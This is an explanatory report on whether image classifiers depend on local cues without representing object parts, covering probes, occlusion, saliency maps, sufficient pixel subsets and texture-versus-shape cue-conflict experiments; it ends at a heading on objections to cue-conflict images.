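# Whether vision models rely on local cues without representing the parts as objects

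## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as tabby cat, school bus or black swan. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. A network that names bird species correctly must be responding to something in the photograph that differs between species, which can be as small as the beak, a patch of colour on the wing or the texture of the breast feathers. The beak's pixels can be enough to identify the species, even if the network has no internal state that represents the beak as a separate object with an outline, a colour and a place on the bird. People tend to conclude that such a network has learned about beaks, which may be true but doesn't follow from its correct answers.

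A *local cue* is a small image region, or a surface pattern repeated across regions, whose presence changes the class score. A *part* is a physical component of the depicted object, such as a beak or a wheel. The two need not coincide. Blue sky, for example, can be a cue for "airliner" but is not part of the aircraft. The word "feature" can mean either a property of the depicted object or something inside the network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) sensibly reserves "feature" for what the network has learned and uses "cue" for the physical object.

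### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*, and a single position in that output is a *unit*. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the correct class scores higher on the labelled photographs.

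The last layer produces one raw score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. A formula called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields positive numbers that sum to one. Geirhos and colleagues give an example from ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, its top three classes were tabby cat at 71.1%, grey fox at 17.3% and Siamese cat at 3.3%. These numbers don't show which pixels produced them, so an investigator has to change the image or look at the layers between the image and the scores.

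### How information travels between regions

What those layers can contain depends on how the network moves information across the image, and the two main designs do this differently.

A *convolutional network*, or CNN, applies small filters at every position of the grid. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), an explainer, gives the example of a 5 × 5 filter, where each first-layer unit connects only to a 5 × 5 block of pixels in three colours, or 75 numbers. A second-layer unit connects to a small block of first-layer units, so it depends on a somewhat larger part of the image. The *receptive field* of a unit is the area of the image that can influence it. (The explainer calls this the "effective" receptive field, a term other authors use for something narrower.) Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field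 in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that each extra layer widens the field by a fixed amount, while subsampling, which keeps only some of the grid positions, multiplies it.

Pixels inside a unit's receptive field have very unequal effects on its output because some reach it by more routes than others. If four layers of filters, each two pixels wide with every weight equal to one, are applied to a single row of pixels, five input pixels can reach a given output unit, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes respectively. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 36 routes and a corner pixel has one. Luo and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added, and its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. By their formula, twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters with equal weights have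 a nominal field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is only about 3.7 pixels. Trained networks fit this formula less neatly, and the region of real influence tends to grow during training. Even so, a unit whose receptive field nominally covers a whole bird may depend mostly on an area the size of the bird's head.

The *vision transformer* has no such built-in locality. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the photograph into squares, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so that a 224 × 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each square into a vector, the *patch token*. The network adds to each token a second learned vector that encodes the square's place in the grid, and puts an extra token, the class token, which corresponds to no square, at the front of the sequence. After the last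 layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone, so information about the beak must reach that token to affect the scores.

The network updates its tokens by *self-attention*. It computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For token *i*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token *j*, divides by a constant, and applies softmax across all *j*. This gives weights A(i,j) that sum to one over *j*, and the update for token *i* is the weighted sum of all the values. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats the cycle. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the heads drew information. Even in the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image, while others stayed local.

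After one layer of attention, the token that began as the image square containing the beak may also hold information about the tail or the sky. The name "beak token" therefore describes only where the token started, and whether its contents come from the beak has to be tested separately.

### Four claims that often run together

One long-standing account of CNNs has them assembling objects out of parts: edges make up wheels and windows, and wheels and windows make up a car. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a widely accepted intuition and quote a 2015 article by LeCun and colleagues, according to which intermediate layers recognise "parts of familiar objects" and later layers combine them. The account bundles together claims that need different evidence. For a bird with a coloured wing patch they would be:

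1. The decision depends on a cue. Changing the pixels of the wing patch changes the species score.
2. The network has a detector for the part. Some unit, or some *direction* (a fixed weighted combination of units), responds to wing patches across many photographs and to little else.
3. The decision uses that detector. Changing the detector's activation, with everything else left alone, changes the species score.
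4. The network holds the part apart from the rest of the object. Its activations mark the squares of the wing patch as belonging together, and as distinct from the wing and body around them.

A network can depend on the wing patch without having a detector for it, for instance by responding to redness anywhere. It can also have a detector that plays no role in a given decision. For example, a network trained on hundreds of species could well have a beak detector and still tell two particular species apart by leg colour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that networks store features as directions, draws the same distinction for representations in general. It defines one claim about the step from input to internal representation (formation) and another about the step from representation to output (use).

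A detector that responds to a red wing patch anywhere in an image may carry no information about which squares the patch occupies or where it ends, so it may not group those squares together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that a vision transformer would have to represent such grouping in relations between tokens, because tokens are its smallest units.

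Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Geirhos and colleagues list visualisation methods among the findings in favour of the parts-to-objects account, because these methods often show object parts when applied to the later layers of a CNN. The resulting images suggest that the network has part detectors, but they have no bearing on whether the class score depends on those detectors, and hardly any on grouping.

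### A working definition

In this report, a network *represents a part as an object* when it has an internal state that is specific to the part, depends on the part's own pixels, and groups the part's patches together and apart from the rest of the whole. The first condition excludes a unit that responds to anything red. The second excludes a "beak" state that the network derives from the eye and the branch, because photographs with an eye and a branch usually have a beak in them too. The third excludes a detector that responds to the part without grouping its patches.

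This is a working definition, chosen because an experiment can check each condition. No field has settled what "representation" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing meanings into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate then represents their excitement, and almost any layer of a bird classifier represents the wing patch, as do the raw pixels. At the middle level, the information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the rest of the system could use, or both. Researchers usually test this by checking whether a simple linear readout can extract the information. At the third level, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues do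 not rank the levels, which they think suit different research projects.

The working definition falls between the second and third levels of this scheme. It is stricter than the second because a linear readout of "wing patch present" would not satisfy the grouping condition, and looser than the third because it does not require use. A network could hold a grouped state for the wing patch without using it to choose the species. Leaving use out of the definition lets experimenters study it separately.

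Some philosophers require more of a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for language models: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion is needed to account for mistakes. Baker and colleagues discuss the human tendency to see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds identically to faces and outlets, and carrying information is all that counts, the area correctly represents "face or outlet" and never makes a mistake. It errs only if its function is to detect faces. Similarly, a supposed wing-patch detector that responds to a red flower could be a faulty wing-patch detector or a working detector of red blobs.

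*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to states inside neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to the last criterion, misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a list of criteria for diagnosing representation can omit misrepresentation. The working definition omits it too. The flower still counts as evidence, because a detector that responds to it is less specific to wing patches.

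### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. Two species of bird, the red-winged and the plain, are identical except that the red-winged species has a red patch on the wing. Nothing else in ordinary photographs of them is red. Each photograph is divided into 196 squares, and in photographs of the red-winged species the patch fills four of them.

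Classifier 1 counts the red squares in the whole image and outputs "red-winged" if there are more than two. Classifier 2 has a unit, the wing-patch detector, that compares every location with a template of red bordered by wing feathers and switches on if any location matches. It outputs "red-winged" when the unit is on. Classifier 3 groups adjoining squares of the same colour and stores two entries for each group, its colour and its position relative to the bird. It outputs "red-winged" if some group is red and lies on the wing. All three score 100% on ordinary photographs.

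Now alter the photographs in three ways.

| Change to the photograph | Classifier 1: red squares | Classifier 2: wing-patch detector | Classifier 3: grouped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red flower, six squares in size, added behind a plain bird | Count rises from 0 to 6; output changes to "red-winged" | Detector stays off; output stays "plain" | A new group appears: red, in the background; output stays "plain" |
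| The red moved from wing to tail on a red-winged bird | Count stays at 4; output stays "red-winged" | Detector switches off; output changes to "plain" | The group remains red and its position changes to "tail"; output changes to "plain" |
| The patch masked with the colour of the surrounding wing | Count falls to 0; output changes to "plain" | Detector switches off; output changes to "plain" | The group disappears; output changes to "plain" |

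Masking the patch has the same effect on all three outputs, so it shows only that each decision depends on the patch. The flower and the relocated red distinguish Classifier 1 from the others.

No row separates Classifier 2 from Classifier 3 by output. To tell them apart one has to look inside, and there the contrast is plain: Classifier 2's detector is in the same state whether the red has moved to the tail or gone altogether, whereas Classifier 3's stored entries differ. An experimenter could also overwrite the colour entry in Classifier 3 and leave the position entry alone. Classifier 2 offers only one number to change. (Behaviour can mislead in the other direction as well. A version of Classifier 3 whose final rule ignored position would be fooled by the flower and the red tail exactly as Classifier 1 is, even though its grouped state was intact.)

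Accuracy cannot show which of the three rules a classifier uses, because it depends only on the outputs for the test images. On ordinary photographs, "more than two red squares", "detector on" and "red group on the wing" are true of exactly the same images, so adding more photographs of the same kind would not help. The training labels do not favour the grouped state over the red count either, because all three rules fit them without error. This example assumes perfect scores. Two real classifiers with equal accuracy may fail on different photographs, and the pattern of failures can then help to distinguish them. Otherwise, the investigator needs images that separate features which usually occur together, such as the flower, the red tail, or the "cue conflict" pictures that combine one animal's outline with another animal's skin.

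### What a probe can settle

Looking inside a network usually begins with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the frozen network's activations to test what it can extract from them. Researchers collect the activations at some layer for many photographs, label each photograph for the property of interest (wing patch present or absent), and train the probe to predict the label. Belinkov (2021) identifies the method's weak point in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of its use in language research. The probe is trained separately from the network, and the network's own task plays no part in the experiment after the activations are collected. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not whether the network's output depends on the information the probe found.

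Before Classifier 1 adds up the red squares, it must compute the redness of each one. A probe trained on that early stage could learn to tell red on the wing from red on the tail, at least if the birds sit in similar poses. But the next step discards the locations, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe's success that the classifier relies on the wing.

In trained networks too, a probe can decode information that the network doesn't necessarily use. Baker and colleagues mention that a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the middle layers of CNNs trained only to categorise objects. In language models, Belinkov reports, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing an easily probed property did not necessarily reduce performance much. In an earlier experiment, however, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe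 to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement. So probes sometimes find information that the network uses, but it takes an intervention to know when.

The probe may also learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy overstates what the model represents. Belinkov describes Hewitt and Liang's remedy, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. They call the difference *selectivity*. If accuracy were 95% on the true labels and 90% on the random ones, most of the first probe's success would come from memorisation. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity, which is a reason to prefer linear ones.

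However, simple probes can miss information that is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and they warn against concluding from it that "the property is not encoded". When Li and colleagues tested whether two patches belong to the same object, a linear probe did clearly worse than one that could multiply the two tokens' activations together. Results also depend on the layer being probed. In the pose example, the linear decoder fails on the input pixels, even though every later layer gets all its information about the photograph from those pixels.

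## Finding the image region a decision depends on

Whether a decision depends on a cue is the easiest of the four claims to test, because the test mainly involves changing the photograph and measuring the class score. If covering a region and leaving the rest of the photograph in view changes the decision, the region is *necessary*. If the decision stays the same when everything except the region is covered, the region is *sufficient*. A region can be either one without being the other, so a test of one does not establish the other.

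### Sliding occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct class, moved the square and repeated. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, so that the recorded changes form a heat map of the image. With a 32-pixel square and a 16-pixel step, a 224 × 224 photograph needs 169 runs of the network.

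Covering part of an image with a square tests whether a network needs that part to reach its answer. Zeiler and Fergus used this test to find out whether a network was locating the object or relying on the surrounding scene. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" if a ball elsewhere in the picture stayed in view. In a photograph of a car, the score fell most when the square covered the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the object. They show only three photographs, though, which is enough to illustrate the method but not to establish a general rule.

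### Two wings with the same mark

Occluding one region at a time can miss a cue that appears in more than one place. Suppose a bird has the same red mark on each wing. The network computes a response for each wing, 8 if the mark is visible and 1 if it isn't, and uses the larger response as the class score. It names the species if the score is at least 6. Covering either mark alone leaves the score at 8, so the test doesn't reveal that the decision depends on the marks.

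| Covered | Left response | Right response | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Left wing | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Right wing | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Both wings | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A square that covers one wing at a time leaves the score at 8 at every position, because either mark alone is enough to produce that score. The heat map is therefore flat, and an investigator who trusted it would conclude that the marks don't matter, even though the decision depends only on them.

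Covering both marks at once would show that the decision depends on them, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. An image divided into 196 squares has 19,110 pairs of squares and 1,235,780 triples. Animals and vehicles have many duplicate parts, such as eyes, legs and wheels, and a surface pattern such as fur repeats all over the body. A flat occlusion map is therefore weak evidence that a region plays no part in the decision.

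### Gradient saliency

A much faster method uses calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the simplest possible classifier, whose score *S* is a weighted sum of the pixels *I*:

*S*(*I*) = *w* · *I* + *b*

In a linear model with weights *w*, the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A linear formula also approximates a deep network's score for images close to a given photograph *I*₀, although the network as a whole is far from linear. In this formula, *w* is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel at *I*₀, and one backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three colour values at every pixel to produce a *saliency map*.

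The map shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel. Covering a wing is a large change to many pixels, so the map can't establish whether a region is necessary or sufficient for the decision. If the left mark in the example gives a response of 8.0 and the right mark 7.9, a tiny change to the right mark leaves the maximum at 8.0. The derivative at every pixel of the right mark is therefore zero, and the map shows only the left mark. But covering the left wing would lower the score by only 0.1, because the right mark would still give 7.9.

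Simonyan and colleagues noticed the related problem that a map may pick out only the most discriminative part of an object. To outline whole objects, they took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and used a segmentation program to extend the region. On the 2013 ImageNet localisation test, this method mislocated the object in 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had used object locations in training. So the salient pixels do carry information about the object's location.

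*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reports that many gradient-based maps depend on how a network is built and how its inputs are scaled, as well as on the function it computes. Two networks that give the same score to every image could then have different maps. A map may also hardly depend on the network's weights. Some variants multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. In a photograph of a white swan on dark water, that product tends to be large on the swan whatever the network has learned, so even an untrained network can yield a swan-shaped map. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers and computing the map again tests for this. If the new map looks much the same, the original mostly reflects the photograph and reveals little about the network.

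### Random openings in a mask

In *Bubbles*, Gosselin and Schyns (2001) developed a method for finding which visual information people use to categorise faces, objects and scenes. The experimenter covers a picture with an opaque mask that has circular, semi-transparent openings at random positions. The observer tries to identify what is underneath, and the experimenter records which locations were visible and whether the answer was right. Over many trials, the informative locations are those whose visibility correlates with correct answers. The method needs only the observer's responses, so it can be used on networks as well as people, and experimenters have used it with pigeons and rats.

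Bubbles can find the two wing marks. Suppose each mark is visible on 30% of trials, independently of the other, and the observer is right whenever at least one mark is visible and wrong otherwise. When the left mark is visible, accuracy is 100%; when it is hidden, accuracy is 30%, because the right mark is visible on 30% of those trials. The same holds for the right mark, so both stand out. Because the mask hides much of the picture, the method comes closer to testing sufficiency than necessity. Strictly, it tests neither, because it measures each location's average effect across many random combinations of other visible regions.

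Bossens and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, point out that this averaging technique reveals only the regions that contribute linearly to performance. For example, seeing the left wing might raise accuracy by 20 points when the right wing is also visible and lower it by 20 points when the right wing is hidden. If the right wing is visible on half the trials, the two effects cancel and the left wing appears irrelevant. Murray and Gold (2004) similarly object that a rule Gosselin and Schyns use in their analyses holds for observers whose decisions rest on a weighted sum of the pixels, but not in general for nonlinear observers, which include trained networks.

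### Pixels that suffice on their own

Carter and colleagues test sufficiency directly. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class score at or above a chosen threshold when a neutral value replaces all the others. Trying every subset is out of the question, so they search backwards:

1. Start with the whole image. Find the pixel whose masking lowers the score least, and mask it.
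2. Repeat until no pixels remain, keeping a record of the order.
3. Put pixels back on a blank image, last removed first, until the score reaches the threshold. These pixels are the first subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another. Stop when what remains can no longer reach the threshold.

The search guarantees that masking any one further pixel would take the score below the threshold, but not that the subset is the smallest possible. Carter and colleagues used each pixel's average over the data as the neutral value, because masking with zeros affected the predictions more.

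For the bird with two marks and a threshold of 6, the procedure finds one mark, masks it, finds the other, and stops because the rest of the image scores only 1. Carter and colleagues prove that it recovers every region in cases like this, where the score is the maximum over separate regions and each region passes the threshold alone but fails if it loses any pixel. If the score were the smaller of the two responses, so that the network needed both marks, the procedure would return a single subset containing both, while occlusion would easily find each mark.

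Such searches are slow because the first pass takes 524,800 runs of the network for a 32 × 32 pixel image and about 1.26 billion for a 224 × 224 one. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) therefore searches over *superpixels*, patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It blurs everything outside the chosen patches and requires the network's score to stay at or above 90% of the original. One photograph often has several minimal sets of patches, so duplicates like the two wing marks seem to be common in real images.

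### Overinterpretation

Carter, Jain and two colleagues, who had introduced sufficient input subsets, then applied the idea to networks with high test accuracy in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (NeurIPS 2021). They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird. They trained convolutional networks of three designs on whole photographs. Then they ran the backward search on each image, kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest (about 51 of 1,024) and set the rest to zero.

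Accuracy on the test images, in per cent, was as follows.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Whole | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Whole | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The networks were as accurate on the selected specks as on the photographs, and on average slightly more confident. Four people classified 100 of the sparse images and got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that a person would find meaningless.

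The result could have been overconfidence on strange inputs, so the researchers trained new networks on the specks alone (the fourth row). Accuracy held up on unseen images, and they concluded that the specks contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. This evidence is slightly weakened because a trained network chose the pixels based on its own prediction. The positions of the surviving pixels may therefore reveal the class, and a new network could learn from those positions. The last row avoids this problem because its pixels were chosen at random, and some 50 of them still allow about 50% accuracy on ten classes.

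The selected pixels are also specific to the network used to select them. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached 25.8% on the same images. A backward search also finds pixels that keep the network's score high on a blank background, but the network may depend on quite different pixels when the whole photograph is present.

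ImageNet photographs are larger, so Carter and colleagues devised a faster search that ranks pixels by gradient and masks many at each step. For Inception v3, a convolutional network, the pixel subsets that kept confidence at 90% or higher covered 9.1% of the image on average. Across 1,000 photographs, these pixels clustered along the borders. An Inception v3 trained only on selected subsets containing 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy on matching test subsets, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on whole photographs.

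Carter and colleagues infer from the border pixels that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds". But the same fast search also produced edge-heavy subsets on CIFAR-10, where the original search produced a different pattern. (The original search also produced a border cluster in ResNet20, which they traced to how it broke ties.) They respond that every subset is sufficient by construction, whichever search found it. This is a good defence of the claim that border pixels *can* support the classification. The experiments didn't test whether the network normally relies on those pixels, which would require showing that they are necessary.

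### Minimal pixel sets in newer networks

The 2021 study used convolutional networks designed in the mid-2010s. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers from five families, including vision transformers with up to about a billion parameters. Its program, ReX, divides the photograph into four parts, covers them in every combination, and checks which combinations of visible parts preserve the network's top label. It splits those parts further and repeats the whole process from different starting divisions, 20 times by default. Pixels that often appear in the successful combinations rank highest. ReX then adds pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the original label returns, so, like the 2021 study, it tests which pixels are sufficient for the label.

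| Family | Type | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | Convolutional | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA | Vision transformer | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | Vision transformer | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | Convolutional | 23.0–25.0% |

The sizes of the minimal sets don't divide neatly by model type, since the two families with the smallest sets are one of each type. The sets also differed in position. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate model of each family and measured the overlap between minimal sets with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets (1 for identical sets, 0 for no overlap). The average overlap ranged from 0.14 between EVA and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNext and ViT. For one photograph of a seashell, most of the models needed pixels near the top of the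 shell, while a ResNet needed a few pixels elsewhere.

The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. Even if a set covering 5.4% of the image lay wholly inside one covering 23%, their Dice coefficient would be only about 0.38, so 0.14 is low, but less so than it would be for sets of equal size. The Hausdorff distance between the EVA and Inception sets, which measures how far the most isolated pixel of either set lies from the other set, was also large, averaging 139 pixels.

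The size of the region found depends heavily on the search method. For Inception v3, Kelly and colleagues (2025) needed 23.9% of the image to keep the top answer, while Carter and colleagues (2021) kept 90% confidence with 9.1%. Keeping only the top answer is a looser requirement and should allow a smaller set, so the ReX sets are evidently far from the smallest possible. Misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones in the 2021 study, but slightly larger ones in the 2025 study.

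Researchers also disagree about the right threshold. Kelly and colleagues object to setting it as a fraction of the original score. Under a 90% rule, a photograph with a score of 20% would need only 18%, and another class might then score higher. Their own rule requires the top class to stay the same but allows the network's confidence in it to be very low.

### Unfamiliar images and cues outside the object

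All the masking methods produce images unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square on it or a few patches on a blank field. When the score falls, the network may have lost a cue, or it may be reacting to the mask itself. Researchers have tried random pixel values, average values, zeros and blurring, but each makes the image unnatural in a different way.

Kelly and colleagues accept that almost every image ReX creates is unfamiliar in this way. They suggest that Inception's sets may be large because it has trouble with masked images, and that the very small sets of other models may be a sign of overfitting. If the first suggestion is right, the families differ partly in how well they handle blank backgrounds, and the table above can't be taken as a ranking of how much of an ordinary photograph each network uses. A finding is more credible when several kinds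 of mask give the same result. For removing one cue, a natural-looking replacement, such as wing-coloured feathers over a wing patch, is better still.

The region may also lie entirely outside the object. For a photograph of a pizza, Carter and colleagues found a sufficient subset mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda the subset included bamboo, and for a traffic light it was sky. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) also found background effects in a comparison of 40 classifiers chosen to span a range of accuracies and designs. In both of the study's image sets, a cat on a concrete wall and an airplane on sky or clouds stood out from the same objects on other backgrounds.

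If a model's decision depends only on the sky, no part of the object explains it. But even if a background region is enough to produce the decision, a region on the object may be enough too. The bamboo alone may lead the model to answer "giant panda", and so may the face alone, just as either wing was enough for the bird. To test this, an investigator has to cover the bamboo, then the face, then both.

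### From a region to what the network encodes

Even when a method locates the right region, we still don't know which of its features the network uses. Bossens and Op de Beeck give the example of a subject that decides by the orientation of a line segment. Bubbles will show where the segment is, but the experimenter has to look there and infer that the relevant feature is orientation. Similarly, if a map has a bright spot on a bird's beak, the viewer has to infer whether the network is using the beak's colour, its outline, its contrast with the feathers behind it, or a dark dot at its base, since it could be any of these.

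The internal unit that responds most strongly to an image may not be responding to the region the decision depends on. In a photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, although the classifier's score was most sensitive to the wheel.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also reports how a network's layers respond when the same part of the face is covered in five photographs of dogs facing the camera. For each pair of dogs, it counts how often the resulting changes in activation have opposite signs. In the fifth layer, this disagreement was 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random places on the dog. Hiding an eye thus had a fairly consistent effect from one dog to the next, which hints that the layer treats eyes alike. However, a unit that responds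 to any dark, round spot would have the same effect, and by the seventh layer the difference between facial parts and random places had almost disappeared.

An occlusion map of the red-winged bird would highlight the same single spot for all three of the earlier classifiers, because it shows only that the decision depends on the pixels of the wing patch.

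## Separating texture, local shape and colour

Experimenters test which property of a region a network uses by changing one property throughout the image and leaving the others as intact as they can. *Texture* is repetitive fine surface detail, such as fur, that stays recognisable when its pieces are rearranged. *Local shape* means the contours of a small piece of an object, such as an ear or a paw, and *global shape* means the outline and layout of the whole. These categories overlap. For instance, Geirhos and colleagues count a photograph of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape.

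### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test is the *cue-conflict* experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. They also found that people and networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still for line drawings. But silhouettes and line drawings are as unfamiliar to these networks as masked photographs are, so for the cue-conflict experiment the researchers wanted pictures that kept the statistics of photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

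They made them by *style transfer*, a technique that uses a trained CNN to measure two aspects of an image. The "content" is the set of activations at each position. The "style" is a table called a Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of filters in a layer:

*G*(*i*, *j*) = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) *F*ⱼ(*p*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of filter *i* at position *p*, and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large if the two filters tend to respond in the same places. Rearranging the positions leaves the matrix unchanged, so the matrix serves as a measure of texture. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content resembles a photograph of a cat and its style resembles a close-up of elephant skin, producing a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. ResNet-50, which had classified the original photograph as a tabby cat, gave this version 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for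 indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% for black swan.

The full set had 1,280 images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. If *n*ₛ answers match the shape and *n*ₜ match the texture, then

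shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

The shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues also told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category, and even this group showed a substantial shape bias.

### What training does to shape bias

The same study found that the networks' preference for texture depends heavily on their training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs (60.2% compared with 76.1%), but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary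 photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) traced part of the texture bias to data augmentation, the random alterations that engineers make to training images.

More recent results also show that shape bias depends on training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the usual shape bias of neural networks at 0.2 to 0.4. They trained networks on images that began blurred, weak in colour and low in contrast, then improved during training in line with measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On 1.5 million photographs, one version of this training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0%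 compared with 63.0%). Contrast had the largest effect. In a separate comparison, changing only the contrast produced a shape bias of 0.73, changing only the blur produced 0.41, and changing all three produced 0.85.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that models combining vision and language rely more on shape than plain image encoders do. Written instructions can shift these models towards either shape or texture, but they work better for texture.

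A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean better use of shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe a model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network can therefore raise its score just by getting worse at texture. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) also try to avoid this weakness with the scrambled-object test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Lu and colleagues found something similar with abstract shapes hidden in scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs has a high shape bias, but it recognised only 14.3% of the shapes, and its activations grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

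Low absolute scores are also a problem with the original images. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet CNNs to use all 1,000 classes, the networks' classifications matched the shape in about 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in about 21%. Most matched neither, so shape bias describes a minority of these networks' responses.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

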